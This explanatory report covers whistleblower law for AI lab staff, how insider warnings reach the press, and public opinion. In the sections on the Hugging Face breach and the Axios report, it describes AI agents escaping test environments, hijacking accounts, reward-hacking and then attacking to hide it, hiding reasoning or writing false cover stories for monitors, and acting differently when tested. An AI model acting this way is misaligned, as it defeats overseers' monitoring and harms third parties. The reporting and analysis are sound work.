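### The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule

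Federal securities law gives AI employees some protection wherever they work. Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule.

The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. That case was a precedent for the complaint by OpenAI insiders in 2024, which made a similar allegation about their employer's agreements.

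An employee who reports to the SEC in writing and then suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. If her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, she can also receive 10 to 30% of the money collected.

All this depends on a possible violation of securities law. A company might commit one by telling investors that a model was safe when its own tests showed otherwise. Building the model or accepting its risks would not be enough.

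### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group of people than any of the American laws. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, former staff and job applicants. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives is particularly important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

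The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extended this protection to reports about breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. Breaches include both unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The protection also covers reports about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

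Developers of the most capable general models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which roughly means risks of large-scale harm to the public. A worker who thinks a lab has ignored such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach of the law, whereas the same report from an American colleague would only describe a danger.

An employee can report internally or go directly to an authority. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online channel for these reports. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets staff ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them.

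The Directive also protects some disclosures to the press. The employee must usually first have reported to an authority and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or have little chance of success.

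If the employer punishes her, it must prove it had another reason. She can claim compensation and temporary relief under national law, and an employment contract cannot waive her rights. Because these remedies depend on each member state's law, an engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office but might find no European court able to reinstate her. Google DeepMind's London staff fall outside the Directive too. They rely on the UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act, which protects reports of dangers to health and safety and, under strict conditions, disclosures to the press.

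### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Democrat, and four other senators. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of the size of the company or the model.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report either a security failure that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology or an "AI violation". An AI violation is a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin emphasises in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that an employee would not need to prove that anyone had broken the law.

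The bill's text refers to a failure to respond to a danger, although Sayidali and colleagues describe it more broadly as protecting disclosure of the danger itself. When a researcher first notices a danger, her company has not yet failed to respond. A court might still protect her first report to a manager, because otherwise the bill would discourage people from raising concerns early. The drafters could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

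The recipients of protected reports include regulators, law enforcement agencies, managers, and any member or committee of Congress. A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, under procedures that already apply to aviation whistleblowers. If the Secretary had not decided after 180 days, the worker could go to federal court and have a jury trial. The worker could not waive these rights, even by agreeing to arbitration.

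The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. The hypothetical engineer described earlier lost $140,000 in cash pay and $840,000 in unvested shares when her employer dismissed her. Double back pay would give her $280,000 for the lost cash, and reinstatement with the same seniority could let her shares start vesting again. The bill does not define back pay, so a court would have to decide whether to double the value of any shares that should have vested before she was reinstated.

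Congress has moved slowly on the bill. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of 5 June 2026. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass the proposals. Whether the amendment becomes law depends on the final defence act, which Congress usually completes in December.

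The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, includes its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill could replace state protections that some employees already have.

### One warning and five recipients

Suppose a safety researcher sees an early model evade its monitoring in tests. Her company plans to train a much larger version, which she believes could escape control and kill hundreds of people in one incident. Her manager reviews the results and decides to go ahead. The company has broken no law and has followed its published safety framework.

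The table shows whether each regime would protect her from retaliation, assuming she works where it applies and a court accepts her view of the danger. For California, it also assumes she is a covered employee. "No" means the regime would not protect her, which does not make the report illegal.

| Regime | Manager | State attorney general | Congress | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
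| California: SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| California: general law | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York: general law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois: SB 315, from 2027, with the general law | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Possibly, if under contract | No |
| SEC rule | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Doubtful | No, and doubtful for the AI Office | No | No | Doubtful |
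| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | No |

It is unclear whether SB 53 protects employees who take their concerns to Congress. The Act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. A researcher in California who wants to brief a senator would do better to speak to the state attorney general first, or get legal advice.

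Almost none of the laws in the table protect a report to an outside evaluator, although an evaluator may understand the warning better than any other recipient listed. Illinois offers the only real possibility, because its general law protects a report to a supervisor at an organisation under contract with the employer, if that supervisor informs the employer. Legislators elsewhere did not treat evaluators as authorities. This gap is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, a dispute that involved contact with METR.

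Small changes to the facts would change these answers. If the researcher expected the model to kill 30 people, SB 53 would no longer protect a warning about that danger, though New York's and Illinois's general laws still could. If the company had promised in its safety framework to stop training after such a test result and then carried on, it would probably have violated SB 53, and California's general law would then protect a report to a manager or the attorney general. In Illinois, from 2027, the new clause might even allow her to go to a newspaper about a similar broken promise.

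### Rules that followed earlier disclosures

The federal bill has the clearest link to the events of 2024. Its sponsors said they introduced it because AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged people who wanted to report to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill addresses this problem by banning contractual waivers. Grassley had written to OpenAI about the same problem nine months earlier.

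The origin of the clause on stolen technology is less certain. It closely fits the security weaknesses that Aschenbrenner said he reported to OpenAI's board and those that Saunders described to the Senate. But the sponsors did not present it as a response to either man in their announcement, and senators had other reasons to worry about foreign theft.

SB 53 meets some of the demands in the June 2024 letter. Large developers must now pass anonymous reports to their directors, but the Act does not protect disclosure to an independent organisation or the public, and it does not ban non-disparagement clauses in general. The letter may have influenced the Act, or the legislature may have borrowed from ordinary whistleblower law, which has long included anonymous channels.

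The European Directive and the SEC rule are older than these disputes. Sayidali and colleagues trace the American financial protections to scandals in which insiders had kept silent. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers want Congress to act before a scandal this time.

Support for the federal bill has grown among specialists. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center. But even people alarmed by the disclosures do not always make employee protection a priority. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that September, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for strong legislation.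 At a minimum, it demanded binding safety standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws. It listed whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved attention. Kokotajlo was one of the individual signatories.

### Objections to these protections

Employers can fairly complain that the triggers for protection are vague. A safety researcher's job is to say when a model looks dangerous, so almost any email she writes might later count as a protected report. Employees, however, worry that their reports won't qualify. The Institute for Law & AI expects California's threshold to discourage them from reporting, because nobody can calculate in advance whether an untested model endangers more than 50 people.

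Supporters of the federal bill reply, correctly, that "substantial and specific" danger has been part of federal employment law for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. But these precedents may not help AI researchers much. The federal appeals court that hears these cases considers how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how serious it would be. A warning about a model the company has not yet trained could look speculative on the first two factors. The standard seems workable for demonstrated flaws but much less reliable for forecasts.

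A second complaint is that staff could misuse the protection in ordinary employment disputes. An engineer who expects a bad performance review could file a safety report and then present any dismissal as retaliation. SB 53 lets the company defend itself with evidence that it had an independent reason for the dismissal, and a temporary court order does not prevent the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct. A company with records of poor work that predate the report should usually win, but one that put its criticisms in writing only after the report may lose, even if they were honest.

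Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily judge such disputes, but a statute can give a court the power to examine the company's records. SB 53 might not help in a case like this, because a chatbot can endanger children without causing any of the three kinds of catastrophe the law covers. She would probably have to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some other law.

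The companies' strongest objection is that a report about a dangerous model may reveal how to build or steal it. The American laws reduce this risk by protecting reports to officials rather than to the public. California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and its officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on. Federal trade secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A researcher whose employer has broken no law may therefore be protected from dismissal under SB 53 but lack federal immunity for any trade secrets in her report.

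Whistleblowers still depend on officials to keep the information safe, but the Institute for Law & AI found no requirement in SB 53 that the state's external channels be anonymous or confidential. It also doubts that the reports would achieve much, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law. This is a weakness in AI regulation more than in whistleblower law, but an employee who risks her career to make a report will want to know that somebody can act on it.

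### Use of the protections so far

AI insiders' best-known use of these rules is still their 2024 letter to the SEC, which concerned the right to report rather than the safety of a model. There is little evidence of how California's protections work in practice because they are less than a year old, employees' reports are confidential, and companies can settle retaliation claims without a public ruling. A lack of known cases could mean that staff have had nothing to report, that they do not trust the law, or that the law has worked without publicity.

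From 1 January 2027, the California attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information about the covered employees' disclosures that the office has reviewed.

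## How warnings and documents reach the public

California's annual reports will give totals rather than the warnings themselves, so the public will learn little from them about any particular model. The warnings that reached the public in the autumn of 2026 came through channels that American law barely protects. Two OpenAI employees spoke to The New York Times, more than two dozen people spoke to Axios, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote seven posts on X.

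### From first contact to publication

Some employees write to a reporter whose work they have read, and some reporters approach employees first. Either way, the employee needs to think about secrecy before the first message, because a company can search the laptops and accounts it provides and can often see who opened which file. Reporters usually ask sources to use a personal phone and an encrypted app such as Signal, but these precautions do not remove the risk. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the personal phones of three researchers before dismissing them in October 2026, and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with a researcher at Redwood Research.

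The source and the reporter then agree on terms. "On the record" means that the reporter may quote the source by name. "On background" usually means that the reporter may quote the source but will describe them only loosely, for example as an OpenAI employee. "Off the record" means that the reporter may not print the information but may look for someone else to confirm it. People use these phrases differently, and reporters generally don't feel bound by conditions a source adds afterwards, so it is best to settle the terms at the start.

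Next, the reporter has to confirm that the source works at the lab. A badge, a payslip or a video call can help, as can questions that only an insider could answer. Emails alone prove very little. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) exposed a much-quoted psychology expert who did not exist, and a fake lab employee would be no harder to create.

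Sources also have to check that reporters are who they say they are. Tom's Hardware describes an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called Acutus. The recipient could find no record of a reporter by that name there, and detection software flagged the email as AI-generated. The site's code contained a system for collecting quotes through automated written exchanges. An investigator also linked the site to OpenAI's political operation. An OpenAI employee who confided in "Michael Chen" might therefore have been talking to people friendly to the company.

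If the source supplies a document, the reporter compares its layout, names and dates with those in documents she knows are genuine. She may also examine the file's metadata or ask another employee whether he recognises the document. A genuine document can still mislead if it is a draft that nobody adopted, or one email from a long exchange in which a later message settled the problem.

These checks can also expose the source. In 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, received a secret report on Russian hacking from Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, and gave the government a copy to find out whether it was real. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report. The agency found that only six people had done so, and that only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept from her work computer. She went to prison. A company can also send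 staff slightly different versions of a memo, so that an exact quotation reveals whose copy leaked. Reporters therefore sometimes paraphrase a document they could have printed in full.

Reporters then look for other people who can confirm the story. A careful reporter asks each source how they know, because several people who heard the story from the same colleague count as one source. Suppose a reporter thinks it equally likely that a lab did or did not skip a safety test, and that any one source is twice as likely to describe a skipped test if the lab skipped it than if it didn't. One source raises the odds that the lab skipped the test to 2 to 1, or 67%. Five sources who each saw the events themselves would double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or 97%. If all five heard the story from the same colleague, the probability stays at 67%.

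Before publication, the reporter sends the company her main claims and a deadline, which might be a week for a long investigation or an hour for breaking news. The company can deny a claim, correct it, add context or decline to comment. Sometimes its answer settles whether a document is real. In 2025, for example, Meta confirmed that the chatbot rules Reuters had obtained were authentic. The notice also gives the company time to publish its own version first or start looking for the source. In a published story, "did not immediately respond" means only that no answer had arrived when the story went out.

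An editor reads the article before it is published, and so does a lawyer if the story is risky. Someone other than the reporter often writes the headline, which can leave out the article's qualifications. For example, Fortune ran the Associated Press story on Coxon under a headline about what he had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab". According to the story, he had split those years between OpenAI and Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months.

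### What anonymity costs and what a document adds

When a source is anonymous, readers have to trust the reporter instead. They can look up a named critic's job, shareholdings and earlier opinions, and colleagues who remember things differently can contradict her in public. With an anonymous source, they have only a description such as "sources familiar with the internal debates", which could mean someone who led the debates or someone who heard about them from a friend. Anonymous sources also put less of their reputation at risk if they exaggerate.

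Without anonymity, sources will often say nothing. A newspaper that refused all anonymous sources would hear mainly from people who had already left the labs. Editors can reduce the drawbacks of anonymity by printing as much as is safe about how the source knows the information and by explaining why she needs anonymity.

A document preserves a warning's original wording and date. After an accident, people tend to remember having had doubts, and they may remember those doubts as stronger than they were. An email sent before the accident is free of that hindsight. It also records who received the warning. Altman's signature on OpenAI's exit papers mattered for the same reason. But an email rarely records what happened next, such as a conversation in the corridor or a change the team made a week later, so a reporter needs to learn that from people.

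### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times published an article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman about warnings inside OpenAI. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced its opening the same day. The article reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because they worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees, whom OpenAI had not authorised to speak publicly, said that the company added no security measures.

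The reporters had viewed messages in which the employees set out their worries, so there is little reason to doubt that the warnings existed. The evidence that OpenAI did nothing more is weaker. It rests on the word of the workers, who may not have known about every measure the company took, particularly if another team was responsible. The reporters also wrote that executives had "ignored" the warnings, but the executives did reply, so "overruled" would be more exact. That is arguably a more serious charge, because it means the executives had considered the problem.

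OpenAI had already published evidence that the two employees were right about its inadequate monitoring, whatever their managers told them. In its August report on the breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). These signs were traces of the models' activity on computer systems, separate from the employees' emails. The earliest signs date from May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts that month and looked for weaknesses in the site itself, weeks before OpenAI's monitoring tools raised any alert.

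OpenAI has said more publicly about the monitoring than about the emails. On 31 August it answered a letter about the incidents from Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Constantin reports that the reply did not mention the employees' warnings, an omission that Casar and other members of Congress complained about two months later. Whether the omission was concealment depends on how precise Casar's questions were. In late October OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

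OpenAI meant the replay to reassure people about the future, but it also strengthens the employees' case. If better monitors would have given more than a day's warning, then monitoring was a good reason to delay a test. However, detecting an attack in a replay is easier than detecting one as it happens, because OpenAI's engineers already knew what the attack looked like. The announcement also leaves open how many false alarms the same monitors would raise in an ordinary week.

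A defender of the executives could argue that big companies receive many warnings, and the public hears only of the ones that precede a breach. If OpenAI's staff sent their bosses fifty a year and one preceded a breach, newspapers would report that one and not the forty-nine that came to nothing, so nobody could judge from this case how often executives should have listened. The emails, as the Times described them, also concerned monitoring in general and did not predict an attack on another company. But the executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason for going ahead and did not tell the employees that their concerns about monitoring were mistaken, which is more damaging than the warning itself.

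Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wants OpenAI's management replaced. He expects the story to become "Exhibit One" if anyone sues over the harm its agents caused. In such a lawsuit, a court could order OpenAI to hand over the whole exchange, including any later messages that help the executives, and outsiders could then see how the discussion ended.

The emails also show how timing affects what gets published. Two engineers wanting closer monitoring of an internal test would have been a minor story in the spring, if any newspaper had run it. The story became major news only after the models had broken out, when publishing it could no longer prevent the attack.

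### The Axios report of 24 November

The sources for Mills's Axios article of 24 November described both the present and their fears about the future. The article moves between the two, so readers can easily confuse them.

The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released, and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. They said that in internal tests the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and that researchers had found no technical solution for the most advanced ones. Besides the split over further training, the sources described a debate about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

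They gave two technical reasons. One is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many approaches to a task and gets a reward when it passes a test, even if it cheated. More capable models find more ways to cheat, including ways around their safety restrictions. In one public example, agents attacked Hugging Face to hide their cheating.

The other reason concerns the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which monitors read to catch a model that is planning to break a rule. According to the sources, more advanced models work out more of the answer without writing it down, and some internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" for the monitors. If so, a monitor could read every word and still approve a model that was breaking the rules. This claim is the hardest in the article to assess because Mills does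 not say how often it happens. A model that hides its reasoning once in a million runs poses a different problem from one that does it every day.

People with direct knowledge doubted that a release would be safe and also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", after which many current safety methods would stop working. The people making these forecasts and judgements of character know far more than the public about the models, but perhaps not much more about what a chief executive will do under pressure.

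Axios used an even stronger version in its headline, calling the models "too powerful to ever release". Nobody Mills quotes goes that far, and some of her sources thought the problem could be fixed.

OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its new safety requirements, while Anthropic's responded more directly to the idea of keeping models inside the companies. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point that cancelling a launch doesn't remove the danger, because it involved a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

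Neither reply, as Mills printed it, denies that the models were hard to control. This is only weak support for the story, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products. The next day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly attacked another Axios article, on whether people at his company think humanity will surrender some of its autonomy to AI. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to give up free will. Amodei was evidently willing to argue with Axios that week, so the fact that he did not dispute the story about unsafe models in this exchange adds a little support.

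Public statements by the companies' leaders also make the sources more believable. Sam Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had quoted a line from an essay by Amodei saying that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. These statements confirm that leaders at the top of both companies share the worry, but they are not independent evidence of how any unreleased model behaved in a test.

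Two dozen sources are enough to show that a serious argument is going on, but not what most employees think at companies with thousands of staff, because worried people have more reason to speak to a reporter than contented people do. Several of the sources may also have been describing the same few tests. They disagreed about whether the labs should stop training, so they were probably not running a coordinated campaign.

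### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon, 27, announced on X, without going through a reporter, that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability, and self-improving AI would make itself more capable without human work.) He predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt".

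The Anthropic researcher who quit made a narrower argument than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

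Much of this is opinion, and Coxon revealed no test result, document or incident. In *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios interview published the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. His most concrete observation was that models now know when researchers are testing them and think about it, which he called a daily fact of the work. That makes safety tests less reliable, since a model might behave well only when it believes it is being tested.

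#### How far the posts spread

The Associated Press wrote in Fortune that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, which may include repeat views by the same person, so the number of people was probably lower. By the following day the announcement had more than 115 million views. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported 169 million on 13 September and calculated that this was 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Leike's posts would then have had about 6 million views, although he held a far more senior position.

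Coxon's timing may explain part of the difference. The summer's break-ins had already made rogue AI a familiar subject, and on the day he resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reported that hundreds of industry observers responded, many alarmed and others doubtful. Several members of Congress also responded within a day.

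#### Colleagues who agreed

Support from people still at Anthropic gave the posts much of their force. Hubinger wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that a plan was not clearly on track. Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims people intend.

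Coxon's warning covered the period to the end of the decade, a little over four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. paddo conflated the two by attributing to Hubinger a risk of over 10% "this decade". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean roughly 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the danger is greater in some years than in others, and even 4% is enough to support Coxon's claim that AI "could" kill everyone. But readers who concluded that Anthropic's alignment chief expected at least a one in ten chance of extinction by 2030 had misread him.

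Stanciuc points out that the figure is a personal estimate. It did not come from an experiment, and another expert with the same information might reasonably give 1% or 50%. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan deserves more attention than the percentage, because it concerns the state of his own department's work. He also had something to lose by making it, since his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public.

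At least two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and paddo reports that colleagues called his account "broadly accurate". Amodei then wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The two men seem to have agreed about the danger but drawn opposite conclusions about whether to go on working. paddo's conclusion that they never disagreed about the facts goes too far, because Coxon's first accusation was that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, and whether a company takes reasonable precautions is partly a question of fact.

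#### Press coverage and doubts about his account

Reporters took up the story within hours. Some explained Coxon's argument, while others focused more on him. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* observed that he had gone from obscure researcher to well-known critic overnight. Coxon did not reply to the Associated Press's messages, but he spoke to Axios and was soon giving other interviews.

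The familiar charge that such warnings are marketing had extra force because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing to gain, because employees have to stay six months before any shares vest and he had left after four. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which could benefit from a scandal at its rival, but he accused both companies, and any law that slowed them down would presumably hurt his OpenAI shares. His finances therefore give little reason to think he was promoting either company.

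Azeem Azhar, an AI investor and researcher whom Deutscher quotes, suggested a good test of Anthropic's sincerity. If the company really believed in this risk, he wrote, it should put it in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so a warning there would expose Anthropic to more legal liability than a post on X.

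In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel disputes the popular story that Coxon was a programmer who one day became frightened of what he was building. Goertzel, who has long worked towards human-level AI himself, argues that Coxon believed in AI doom before joining either lab, and that a network of like-minded people with media experience helped him go public. Effective altruism, the movement in the title, tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Goertzel accepts that Coxon seems sincere and technically able.

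If Goertzel is right about Coxon's earlier beliefs, the resignation is weaker evidence than it first appears. A researcher who becomes terrified while working at a lab has presumably seen something there that changed his mind, but one who was already terrified when he joined may have seen nothing new. The same caution applies to some of the colleagues who agreed with Coxon, since people often join safety teams because they already fear AI. Coxon's argument about competition would be unaffected, because it does not depend on when he first thought of it.

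The publication Pirate Wires questioned Coxon's independence in a post on 24 September. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to an internet forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm representing many prominent AI safety campaigners, was booking his interviews. One of them also claimed that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, another well-known campaigner, in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The post includes no response from Coxon or the firm.

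This allegation is weakened by its reliance on unnamed sources, and Pirate Wires published no contract or email with it in the post. Even if it is true, there is nothing wrong with a 27-year-old who has 100 million views asking for help managing his schedule. Bookings made before he posted would be more significant, because they would mean that the campaign was already under way. His denial could damage him. If he had help when he said he had none, readers would have reason to be more careful about things that only he can vouch for, such as what he saw at Anthropic. Hubinger's and Amodei's statements would be unaffected.

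### The three cases compared

| | Warnings before the breach | Axios report | Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence offered | Emails that reporters viewed, and the workers' account | Interviews | His own experience and judgement |
| Can readers identify the speaker? | No | No | Yes |
| Corroboration | OpenAI's own report on its missed signals | More than two dozen sources, though some may overlap; leaders' public worries | Named colleagues, and partly his chief executive |
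| What an outsider could check | The timeline of the breach; the emails, if a court or Congress obtained them | The mathematical results of unreleased models, but not the safety tests | His job and the public replies; little about what he saw |

The emails do best on most of these measures, even though nobody outside knows who wrote them. They were written before the event, they made a claim that later facts could contradict, and the company's own investigation confirmed them. Their weakness is that the public doesn't know how the exchange ended, which OpenAI could fix by publishing it.

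Coxon is the easiest to identify and question, but knowing his name does not make his prediction easier to test. Most of the argument about him has been over his shares, his past and his helpers, which people could look into once he was named. The Axios sources avoided that attention. They also made the most important factual claim of the three, that the newest models resist control in tests, which is the hardest for outsiders to check. An outside evaluator with access to the models could probably settle much of it by repeating the tests and publishing how often the models resisted control.

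The size of the audience had little to do with the strength of the evidence. Coxon got 169 million views for offering an opinion about the whole industry in seven short posts. Freedman's X post announcing the Times story about the emails, which concerned how one company had monitored one set of tests, had about 8,000 views when Marcus copied it. The comparison is rough, because the post was only hours old and the Times has millions of readers of its own.

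## What coverage does to public opinion

A post's view count can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. News stories about a "backlash" against AI often mix up attention (how much people read and talk about AI), opinion (what they think of it) and action (what they do about it, such as protesting or switching their vote). A person can follow every story about rogue AI agents and still like the technology, and someone who wants AI stopped may still choose a candidate based on food prices.

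### An experiment on news and public discussion

The effect of news coverage is hard to measure because editors choose subjects that people already care about. If Americans talk more about AI in a week full of articles about it, the articles may have prompted the discussion, or one event may have caused both. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided this problem by persuading small American news outlets to publish articles at randomly chosen times.

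For each trial, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and a group of two to five outlets willing to cover it together. The outlets agreed on a specific subject and prepared their articles. The researchers then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose one for publication. The other week served as the comparison. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

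On the first day, the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4%. Over the week they produced 13,166 extra posts, which was a 10.4% increase for the week and equal to 62.7% of a normal day's total. The effect had disappeared by about the sixth day. Democrats and Republicans responded to a similar degree. Opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' point of view, though this could be because different people were posting, without anybody changing their mind.

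The experiment is good evidence that coverage causes discussion, even when the outlets are small, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a leak. The outlets had to hold the articles for a random date, so none could be breaking news, and the researchers did not compare insiders' revelations with ordinary reporting. A leak also tends to come out when its subject is already in the news, as the OpenAI emails did two months after the company announced the Hugging Face break-in. The New York Times article about those emails very probably got more people talking about AI, but a long feature on AI and jobs might have done the same.

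People can also talk about a subject, and learn about it, without changing their views. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Each had between 3,251 and 4,296 participants, who read either true or false stories. Which story they read strongly affected their factual beliefs, but had almost no effect on their political attitudes or the policies they favoured, at least in the short term. Coverage of AI might persuade people more, because many have had less time to form a view. Months of stories might also change people's views more than a single story does.

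### The polls of autumn 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | What it asked | Sample and margin of error | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
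|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | 59% | 64% | 54% | 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should US AI companies stop development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | 55% | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should they stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, keep the current pace or move faster? | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | 77% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
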